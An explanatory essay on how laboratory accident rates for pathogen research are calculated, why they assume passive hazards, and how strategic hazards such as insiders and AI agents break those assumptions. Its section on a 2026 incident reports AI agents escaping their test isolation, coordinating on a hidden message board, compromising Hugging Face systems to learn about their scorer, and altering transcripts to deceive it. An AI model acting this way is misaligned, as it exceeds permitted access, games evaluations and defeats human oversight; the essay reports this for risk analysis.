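# Laboratory accident rates and hazards that act strategically

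## How laboratory accident rates are calculated and what they assume

A laboratory accident rate is the number of accidents in a group of laboratories divided by the amount of work those laboratories did. Biosafety specialists use such rates to estimate how likely research on dangerous pathogens is to start an outbreak. The method suits passive hazards, meaning those whose behaviour does not depend on information about the barriers around them. A virus may escape through a torn glove or a failed filter, but it does not search for the tear or wait for the filter to fail. Some other hazards kept behind barriers can do both, including dishonest employees and, increasingly, AI systems. Applying accident rates to those hazards requires knowing what the rates assume. The assumptions are easiest to see in pathogen research, where several authors have published their full calculations and criticised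 each other's.

The accident rates discussed here are rates of laboratory-acquired infection, in which a worker catches a disease from material handled in the laboratory. These infections matter to outsiders because an infected worker who feels well goes home and can infect others. Laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, depending on how dangerous their organisms are, and most of the dispute concerns level 3 (BSL3), the second strictest. In an ordinary BSL3 virus laboratory, workers handle samples inside open-front cabinets, where directed airflow protects them and the surroundings. Exposure is measured in laboratory-years, so ten laboratories operating for one year count the same as one laboratory operating for ten years.

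### From four infections to an expected death toll

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They also worked through an example of the calculation they wanted a proper risk assessment to include, for avian influenza that researchers have altered to spread easily between mammals.

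In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) calculate an infection rate from reports that US laboratories made to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about select agents, which are pathogens and toxins under special federal control. Between 2004 and 2010, those reports included four infections in BSL3 laboratories. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated over the seven years, which makes 292 × 7 = 2,044 laboratory-years. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.002, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.

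Most infected workers would not start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation by Merler and colleagues that gave a 10% to 20% chance of a worker's infection escaping control and spreading widely, and simpler models that gave about 5% to 60%. They use the wider range. Multiplying the 0.2% annual chance of an infection in one laboratory by 5% gives 0.01%, and by 60% gives 0.12%, which they round to 0.1%. One laboratory doing this work for one year would then have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic.

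To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assume that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The totals first printed did not match these inputs, and *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected them to between 20 million and 1.6 billion deaths. This gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year, which is an average over many imagined years, nearly all of them without deaths. The range is wide mainly because of the chance of spread and the fatality rate, neither of which appears in accident records. The accident rate is entered as a single number, so it does not widen the range.

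The estimated rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year is uncertain because it rests on only four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. A standard 95% interval for the underlying count runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, so chance alone would allow a rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also acknowledge that the four infections happened in BSL3 laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL2 and BSL4 laboratories because separate figures were not public. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019), about 70% of registered laboratories were BSL3 in December 2016. If the share was similar in the earlier period, the denominator falls to roughly 1,430 and the rate rises to 0.28%, a fairly small change that is well within the 95% interval.

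Lipsitch and Inglesby also applied the calculation to the BSL3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had three accidental infections in 634,500 person-hours between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is about 317 person-years, or roughly a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. The same 5% to 60% chance of spread gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year. Multiplying this risk by the corrected death totals gives about 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

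### From one laboratory to many

A government decides about a field of research more often than about a single laboratory, so the rate has to stretch. Klotz and Sylvester assume that at least ten laboratories will make transmissible avian influenza for ten years. They treat an infection that nobody detects or reports as an escape, since the worker carries it out of the door. If the chance of an escape in one laboratory-year is 0.002, the chance of no escape is 0.998. The chance of getting through a hundred laboratory-years without one is 0.998 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 0.82. The chance of at least one escape is what remains:

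1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

In general, the chance of at least one escape from N laboratories over Y years, at a rate of p per laboratory per year, is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y). For 100 laboratory-years at a rate of 0.002, this is 18%. The expected number of escapes, 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, requires only a correct average rate, but the 18% also assumes that escapes are independent. If they cluster, for example because several laboratories share a faulty procedure, the expected number can stay at 0.2 while the chance of at least one escape falls and the chance of several together rises.

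### A 2,000-fold disagreement

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who ran one of the laboratories in question at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, objected that historical averages ignore the precautions in a particular building. His January 2015 paper, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same CDC reports but estimated less than one infection per million years. His staff work through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets under negative pressure, work in pairs when handling animals, receive a vaccine against the strain under study and take an antiviral drug after any possible exposure. He gave each precaution a factor and multiplied the factors. The table converts his figures to laboratory-years and sets beside each step the objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, published in the same issue.

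| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Divides the rate by | Rate per laboratory-year after the step | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | – | 2 in 1,000 | The denominator is too large, so the rate is a lower bound |
| Count per person with access, for a laboratory of ten people | 3.4 | 6 in 10,000 | People with access differ greatly in the hours they spend inside |
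| Count only viruses, which caused none of the infections, and read "none" as "fewer than one" | 4 | 1.4 in 10,000 | Bacterial laboratories remain in the denominator, and zero events are compatible with a higher rate |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, experienced staff, work in pairs | 10 | 1.4 in 100,000 | The factor is arbitrary |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | 2.9 | 5 in 1,000,000 | The starting rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
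| Antiviral drug after exposure, 80% effective | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | The starting rate already includes prompt treatment, and treatment may come too late |

Fouchier then applied the same method to the chance of spread. He divided the 5% to 60% range by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none, and by 2 because a ferret-adapted virus should spread less well in people. By this calculation, infection followed by onward transmission would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

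The step about viruses fails statistically. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no infections in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)^n. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, so seeing no infections is compatible with any rate up to that limit. With n = 2,044, the limit is 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. The right n is smaller, and the limit therefore higher, because many of those laboratory-years belonged to laboratories that did not work on viruses.

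Infection rates per person-year depend on whether the count measures permission to enter a laboratory or time spent working in it. Fouchier used 70,000 person-years of access to select agents, which puts the BSL3 infection rate at about 0.006% per person-year. The NIAID record, based on hours worked, gives about 1%, some 170 times higher. Much of the gap may come from this difference in counting, though the two records also cover different periods and institutions.

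The factor of 10 for equipment and training is harder to judge. Airtight cabinets surely reduce infections, and a rate drawn from ordinary laboratories probably overstates the risk of an accident at the bench in Rotterdam, but Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured by how much. Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed to three CDC incidents in which staff sent out material that they wrongly believed to be harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Cabinets in the laboratory that sends such material do not protect workers in the laboratory that receives it, who may have no vaccine and no reason to take a drug.

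That April, Lynn Klotz's *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015) compared Fouchier's rate of one in a million per laboratory-year with the rate of two in a thousand from the CDC reports, which is 2,000 times higher. Klotz thought the lower figure implausible given the history of escapes, including recent ones at the CDC's own laboratories. He also objected to the phrase "a million years". Dividing one by the rate gives an average waiting time, and Klotz showed that the chance of at least one infection within that time is 63%, so the phrase does not describe a period of safety. Over ten years, thirty laboratories would have a 45% chance of at least one escape at the CDC rate and a 0.03% chance at Fouchier's. Even at Fouchier's rate, a 10% chance that an escape causes a pandemic with 140 million deaths gives an expected 14 deaths per laboratory per year, more than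 any board overseeing research on human subjects would accept.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that barely more than a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz had offered no way of adjusting the CDC rate for them. But he conceded that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis. The dispute ended with a gap of three orders of magnitude, mostly due to assumptions about how far each precaution lowers the rate. It concerned a virus, which does not choose which precaution fails.

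### Building a rate out of parts

Engineers do systematically what Fouchier did on a small scale, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They split an accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall figure. They usually draw the steps as an event tree, which begins with an event of known frequency and branches wherever a barrier may hold or fail. The probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it. The main US study of the disputed experiments used this method. Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis company in Maryland, carried it out under a $1.1 million contract from the National Institutes of Health, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. One tree, in *Supporting Information Event Tree Details and Probabilities* (2024), starts with the centrifuge. Researchers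 told the analysts that they used one anywhere from every other working day to five times a day, or 125 to 1,250 times per laboratory per year. Later branches cover the ways virus can spread from a spill, which include getting into the air, leaving through the exhaust stack, and contaminating the gloves of the worker who cleans up.

In a hypothetical tree, suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 runs a year, one run in 10,000 causes a leak, a worker breathes in the leaked material one time in 20, and the dose infects one time in 10. The expected number of infections is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 laboratory-years. The analyst needs no data on past infections, which is a great advantage where infections are rare. However, each fraction after the first must be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. For example, a worker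 rushing to clean up a leak may be more likely than usual to tear a glove.

Estimates from probability trees can differ greatly from those based on accident counts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016) used largely Gryphon's numbers and put the probability of a pandemic at 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories over ten years. Multiplying the 18% from the CDC count by the 10% chance of spread that Klotz used in 2015 gives 1.8%, which is a thousand times higher.

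Estimates of the chance of an escape can differ widely. Klotz and Sylvester report that the Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of an escape from a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas at over 70% across its 50-year life, and later at 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the lower figure, criticising among other things its optimistic rates of human error and its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies". Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee and used the first figure as their worst case. That is 2.4% a year, which the compounding formula converts to a 91% chance of an escape from ten laboratories in ten years. If an escape has a 30% chance of leading to a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic is 27%.

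### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these figures, high and low, rest on some version of four assumptions:

1. The laboratories in the sample resemble the laboratories that the estimate is about.
2. The rate stays the same from year to year. Statisticians call this stationarity.
3. One failure does not change the probability of another. This is independence, and it is what allows probabilities to be multiplied as if each stood alone.
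4. The hazard does not react to its barriers, or to the estimate.

Researchers disagree most openly about whether the sample is representative. Lipsitch and Inglesby write that their figure may be too high, for reasons including that most such work takes place in laboratories stricter than ordinary BSL3. They write that it may also be too low, for reasons including that the data are American while the experiments are spreading to countries with looser standards. Fouchier's whole argument is that his laboratory does not belong in the sample.

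The assumption that the accident rate stays constant gets less attention, though both sides give reasons to doubt it. Fouchier prefers the CDC reports to older studies because practice has improved since those studies were written, and he says that his staff follow up every incident with measures to prevent a repeat. A rate that has fallen for these reasons may keep falling. Lipsitch and Inglesby expect the rate to rise as less experienced laboratories take up the work. The formula accounts for neither effect because it raises one fixed number to the power of N × Y.

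Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that quarantine and prompt treatment both work only if someone notices the exposure. An unnoticed exposure defeats both protections, so treating them as independent overstates how much protection they provide together. Human error poses a similar problem, since a tired worker can get several steps wrong on the same afternoon. It caused 67% of the incidents leading to potential exposures in BSL3 laboratories in one set of data and 79.3% in another, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019).

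Nobody in the exchange defends the assumption that the hazard does not react, and for a virus it needs no defense. Publishing the strength of a laboratory's airflow does not make influenza more likely to escape. The assumption fails only when someone acts deliberately, a possibility both sides mention briefly. Lipsitch and Inglesby insist that any assessment must allow for malicious removal of a virus from the laboratory, which would bypass the safeguards whose effects Fouchier had multiplied together. Fouchier agreed that biosafety measures cannot prevent such removal.

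### Accidents and deliberate acts

People agreed that deliberate acts matter, but no one included them in the calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby leave them out of their estimate of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They call for a separate calculation, during the funding pause, of the risk of theft by insiders or outsiders and of misuse of published results by someone who recreates the virus elsewhere. They think the probability is very low for most scientists and laboratories but not zero, and note that scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before. They give no figure and ask for a panel of experts to make the judgement. They also point out that published knowledge stays available for ever, so the risk includes misuse by people who may acquire the skill and motive much later. There is no obvious way to include that risk in a rate per laboratory-year, because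 it continues after the laboratory has closed.

Gryphon Scientific's assessment, the largest official study of the question, kept the same division. The plan in Casagrande (2015), *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, was to model the probability and consequences of accidents and natural disasters quantitatively, and to treat biosecurity, the risk from malicious acts, as a separate task. Casagrande (2016), in summary slides with the same title, called the biosafety part "quantitative" and the biosecurity part "semi-quantitative".

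"Semi-quantitative" usually means using scores or ranked bands in place of measured frequencies. In *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (2023), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, for example, assessors rate the potential for misuse on a numerical scale and then plot probability against impact in a grid. Such scores can rank projects by concern, but nobody can multiply them by 2,044 laboratory-years or add them to an accident rate to get a total. Terrorism analysts have argued at length about whether a deliberate act can have a usable probability at all, but those debating pathogens have mostly deferred the question. Inglesby and Relman (2016), in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, complained that deliberate misuse had received little attention. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a later policy report from Georgetown University,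 still treats the malicious actor and the laboratory accident as two scenarios with separate steps.

Fouchier's letters suggest one reason why accidents and theft are hard to analyze in the same way. To show that his laboratory was safe from accidents, he published the air pressure in its cabinets, the filters used on its exhaust and the antibody levels of its staff. On theft, he wrote that many security measures were also in place but that he could not disclose them in detail, "for obvious reasons".

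## What makes a hazard strategic

Fouchier's secrecy about theft made sense because a thief, unlike a virus, can use what he learns about a laboratory's defences. A strategic hazard chooses what to do based on what it learns about its barriers and the people who run them. This takes several abilities, and a hazard may have only some of them, or have some only weakly. They are worth separating because each undermines a different assumption behind a figure such as 0.2% per laboratory-year.

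| Ability | A weak form | A strong form | Assumption it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information about barriers | An animal feels a door give when it pushes | A burglar has the floor plan | The hazard does not react to its barriers |
| Choosing among options | An animal tries the other door | A thief works out a route that nobody had listed | Failures are independent |
| Keeping what it learns | An animal remembers a latch until the next day | A gang writes down what worked and teaches its recruits | The rate stays the same |
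| Acting differently when observed | A worker wears goggles only when the supervisor is in | An employee planning a theft keeps a spotless record for years | The recorded cases resemble the cases that the estimate is about |
| Responding to the estimate itself | A thief avoids a building that officials call well guarded | A thief picks a building because a low estimate led its owner to cut the guards | The hazard does not react to the estimate |

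With a passive hazard, a torn glove matters only when contaminated liquid happens to touch the tear, and the accident record reflects how often that happens. A hazard that can look for tears will use nearly every one, so the same gloves, torn just as often, lead to a much higher rate of escape. A hazard that can choose its route also makes barrier failures less independent, because it will prefer a route on which a single weakness opens several barriers. If the hazard can remember, the failure rate may not stay steady either. Once an animal has learned to lift a latch, the latch may never hold it again, even if it has held a thousand times before.

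A hazard is strategic if information about a barrier changes what it does next, whatever its goal. It does not have to be malicious or want to escape.

### Viruses, animals and careless workers

A virus behind a leaking glove has none of these abilities. Particles reach the leak at the same rate whether or not others have already got through.

A virus that evolves is a harder case. Suppose that a mutation making it resistant to a drug arises once in every 100,000 copies. An infection that produces a billion copies will include about 10,000 resistant ones before the patient takes the first dose. The drug suppresses the rest and the resistant copies multiply, so the drug fails as a barrier because it has selected for the copies it can't stop. Fouchier's factor of five for an antiviral drug therefore holds only for strains that respond to the drug as the tested ones did. Weakened strains can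 change in a similar way. The live polio vaccine contains weakened virus, and where few people are immune, its descendants have spread and regained the ability to paralyse.

Evolution has no foresight, so natural selection cannot favour a mutation before it is useful. If resistance needed two mutations, each useless alone, the chance of both arising in a single copying would be one in 10 billion, and a billion copies would probably not include one with both. A burglar, by contrast, can spend a week copying a key that is useless until the night he needs it.

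Selection also works only against barriers, such as drugs, vaccines and immune systems, that stop some variants and leave others alive to reproduce. An exhaust filter catches particles regardless of their genes, so the few that get through are no better at it than the rest. An evolving virus fits neither definition neatly, because its genes come to carry information about a drug used against it, but it makes no choices. Because the virus can evolve, a risk analyst needs to remeasure the factor for the drug from time to time, while the factor for the filter depends only on the filter.

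An animal that learns to open a latch comes closer to being strategic. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat first got out by accident, after much scratching, and over repeated trials its escape time fell from minutes to seconds. It got information from the box, tried different things and kept what worked. But it learned about one box at a time and could not plan around a lock it had never touched.

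A careless worker can be either a passive or a strategic hazard. A tired worker who forgets to check a seal is a passive hazard, because nothing he knows about the seal affects what he does. A worker who skips the check on Fridays because he has noticed that nobody reads the log that day is a strategic one. To get home early, he has used information about a barrier, remembered it and changed his behaviour according to who was watching. An accident report could attribute both lapses to human error, but only the forgetful worker fits the assumption of a steady accident rate.

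### The anthrax letters

A malicious insider can have every ability in the table. Lipsitch and Inglesby do not name their precedent for such misuse, but the best-known candidate is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, sent them, using material from a flask in his charge. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

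In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory science behind the investigation. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not settle their source. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or say whether Ivins was guilty.

If the FBI was right, someone with permission to handle the spores took them from the Maryland laboratory and later helped the FBI examine material from the letters. In that case, there was no torn glove, leaking filter or other containment failure for an accident rate to count. If the FBI was wrong, an unidentified person obtained the spores by an unknown route, and nobody can say which laboratory's record the event belongs in.

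### AI agents at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer system. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards during the test. They got around the controls that isolated them, reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

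Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts, which included their written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that agents had improvised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

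METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use did not allow the attack they had to build. They had soon found another way to produce the answers that counted as success, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR used an automated analysis to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the aim more simply, as cheating by finding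 solutions online. METR found the two motives hard to tell apart in many agents, so the two accounts disagree less than they appear to.

Strategic hazards act on their beliefs about the barriers around them, even when those beliefs are wrong. In this case, several hundred agents attacked another company because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set it up to do so, and the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

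The agents do not seem to have wanted to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Fortune also suggested that the models may not have regarded the work as cheating, but METR later read the transcripts and found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Some also raised ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. Among about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. The agents resemble the worker who skips the Friday check, but they could do far more than skip a check.

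The agents used the message board to store and share what they learned. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one agent confirmed a first way into Hugging Face's systems. Afterwards the share rose rapidly to over 90%. Agents with little time left passed their notes to agents with more. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own scores so the others could learn from the results.

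Some of this learning may have outlasted the board. OpenAI dates the first such messages to May. In early July it replaced the system that held them, which wiped the board, and on July 8 agents built another by a different method. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier board existed. Training strengthens rewarded behaviour, and OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting at parts of a system that their task did not cover. Such probing became more common during one training run. A habit formed this way would survive the deletion of every message. Still, METR reports that the agent behind the main board had been able to leave messages for about seven hours before it thought of using them to ask for help. That looks more like a general habit of probing than a memory of the old board.

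OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, the product of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its figures on the tasks support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence about how often models try to compromise infrastructure, but it doesn't show that they lack the abilities they showed in July.

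METR's account also has weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says it withheld nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and that model was one of the two involved in the attack. METR caught it in several errors and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the percentages for motives.

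### Failures without a goal

Other research suggests that AI failures may be better classed as accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that fails is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or behaving inconsistently. They expect inconsistent failures to resemble industrial accidents. If most AI failures are inconsistent, calculating accident rates may suit AI better than treating it as a strategic hazard.

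To measure consistency, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and it is large when the model makes the same mistake every time. Variance is the scatter of the answers around that average. Then

error = bias² + variance,

and "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means that the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means that its errors are all scatter. Because the measure is a share, it can rise while a model improves. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a better model has 0.02 and 0.08. The better model has less of both, but its error-incoherence is 80%, against 25% for the worse one.

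Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

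Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means that they improved faster at identifying the goal than at pursuing it consistently.

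The forum writer RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that this technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity switch between it and the word's ordinary meaning. The difference matters for judging whether a hazard is strategic, because a burglar who unpredictably gets into some houses and not others would score as highly incoherent even though he has the same goal every night.

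Scattered attempts can even help a search if something preserves the successes. Drug resistance arises this way, when random mutations occur and the useful ones survive the drug. Much of what METR describes has the same pattern. Agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, many of their projects failed, and some appear to have crashed their own runs. But if 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 200 chance of finding a way through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%. If the agents share a message board, the others can then use the same method.

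The paper also allows for an exception that covers the July incident. Its authors believe that their tasks rewarded what they meant to reward. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, more capable models' errors will come mostly from consistently pursuing the wrong objective, and they call for more research on that problem. OpenAI found an example of it when it learned that training had rewarded out-of-bounds probing. None of the main experiments gave a model a barrier to get past, and the models were older than those at Hugging Face. The results are a reason to doubt that a single agent would carry a long, secret plan through to the end, but they are much less informative about a large group of agents that pool what they find.

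### What is documented and what is conjecture

The July transcripts show three of the abilities in current AI agents: getting information about barriers, choosing among ways around them, and keeping what works, at least while the agents share a record. Training probably carries such lessons over to later agents, but nobody has isolated the effect.

The evidence that agents try to evade observation is stronger for automated checks than for human observers. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks. At least 20% showed an interest in altering their own transcripts to deceive the scorer, and about 7% did alter them in small ways. Signs of hiding from people were rare and weak.

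There is no documented case of an AI agent responding to a published estimate of its own risk. In the closest case, the agents read the ExploitGym paper and took from it their mistaken belief about the scorer. A goal that outlasts the task is also conjecture. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A large share of the runs also stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something external shut them down.

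## Failure rates when the hazard chooses the conditions

The agents in the July incident chose which barriers to test and when to test them. A barrier's failure rate does not account for such choices. Engineers measure the rate against a particular stream of demands, and the same barrier can fail at a very different rate against another.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% if those numbers are reversed. With cats and dogs in the same proportions as in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%. Each figure is correct for its own mix. Someone who wanted the classifier to fail could show it only dogs, which would raise the error rate to 15%. If they then found a photograph that fooled it, they could show that photograph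 repeatedly and raise the error rate to 100%.

Software engineers call the mix of conditions that a system meets its operational profile. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, define it as a probability distribution over all the inputs the system might receive. If π(x) is the probability that a demand brings condition x, and f(x) is the chance that the barrier fails under that condition, then

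failure rate per demand = Σ π(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all conditions. This is an average, and testing can only estimate it for the profile that the testers used. A hazard that knows f and can choose x will pick the condition where f is highest. The average is a poor guide to that maximum. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the barrier fails once in 10,000 demands whatever the conditions, or that it always fails under one condition in 10,000 and never under the rest.

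The dependence on the profile is a problem even without an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and that test results carry over only if the test cases represent real use. Even representative tests provide weak evidence. They calculate that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, if nobody knows anything else about it. An attacker makes this worse by abandoning approaches that have failed and inventing new ones. Littlewood and colleagues therefore expect that a system under attack will never have a fixed profile.

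### Random faults and design faults

How much a hazard gains by choosing the conditions depends on the kind of fault. A random fault appears when a part breaks or wears out, as when a glove tears or a fan motor burns out. A design fault is in every copy of the barrier from the start, but it causes a failure only under certain conditions. For example, a heat treatment that kills growing bacteria but not their spores will fail on every sample that contains spores and on no others. So f(x) is small and about the same under all conditions for a random fault, while for a design fault it is 1 under a few conditions and 0 under the rest.

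Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design faults. Littlewood and Strigini add that specific, unobvious combinations of events usually trigger these faults, so engineers cannot expose them just by putting the system under more strain, as they might with a bridge.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows what happens when the profile changes. Its guidance units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the software's requirements, and nobody tested the units on it. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software could not convert a number that was too large, and it shut its unit down. The designers had specified a shutdown for any such error because they expected random hardware faults, which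 would leave a healthy backup to take over. But the backup ran the same software, so both units stopped almost together, and the rocket broke up and exploded. No number of Ariane 4 flights could have revealed this failure rate, because none of them followed the new trajectory.

In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions, which led to a public dispute about usage profiles. Intel assumed that every pattern of digits was equally likely, which gave one error in 9 billion divisions. It estimated that an average spreadsheet user, doing 1,000 divisions a day, would meet an error about once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) replied that real calculations do not produce random digits. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 stores a number slightly different from 3, and such numbers trigger the flaw unusually often. IBM put the rate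 at one error in 100 million divisions. It estimated that a user who spent 15 minutes a day on intensive calculation would do 4.2 million divisions in that time and meet an error every 24 days.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. Different assumptions about the kind of numbers being divided account for a factor of 90, and different assumptions about the number of divisions a day account for the rest. IBM made a competing processor, so it had a reason to prefer the higher figure. But an independent study by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found an even wider range of rates per division, from one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications, according to the Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*.

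None of those users was trying to cause an error. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, built a model of the flaw that predicted most of the errors people had reported, and used it to find larger ones. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 always gave a wrong answer on a flawed Pentium, so anyone who knew those two numbers could produce a failure rate of 100%.

In ordinary use it can be sensible to leave a rare design fault alone. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches that some faults can stay hidden forever and so never affect the reliability that customers experience. That is good advice for deciding what to repair first, provided nobody is looking for the faults. Deswarte and Kaâniche,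 in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, rate the usual models, which treat faults as independent random events, as OK for physical faults, roughly OK for most software bugs and "not OK for attacks".

### Choosing the input

Suppose a barrier works under 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely conditions and always fails under the remaining one. A passive hazard that makes one random demand a day will take 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, to encounter the failing condition. A hazard that never repeats a condition will need about 5,000 tries on average, and one that can read the design and recognise the flaw will need only one.

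| How the hazard picks conditions | Average number of tries | Time at one try a day | Time at one try a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10,000 | 27 years | 2.8 hours |
| In order, without repeats | 5,000 | 14 years | 83 minutes |
| In order, from 100 likely conditions that include the flaw | 50 | 7 weeks | 50 seconds |
| By reading the design | 1 | 1 day | 1 second |

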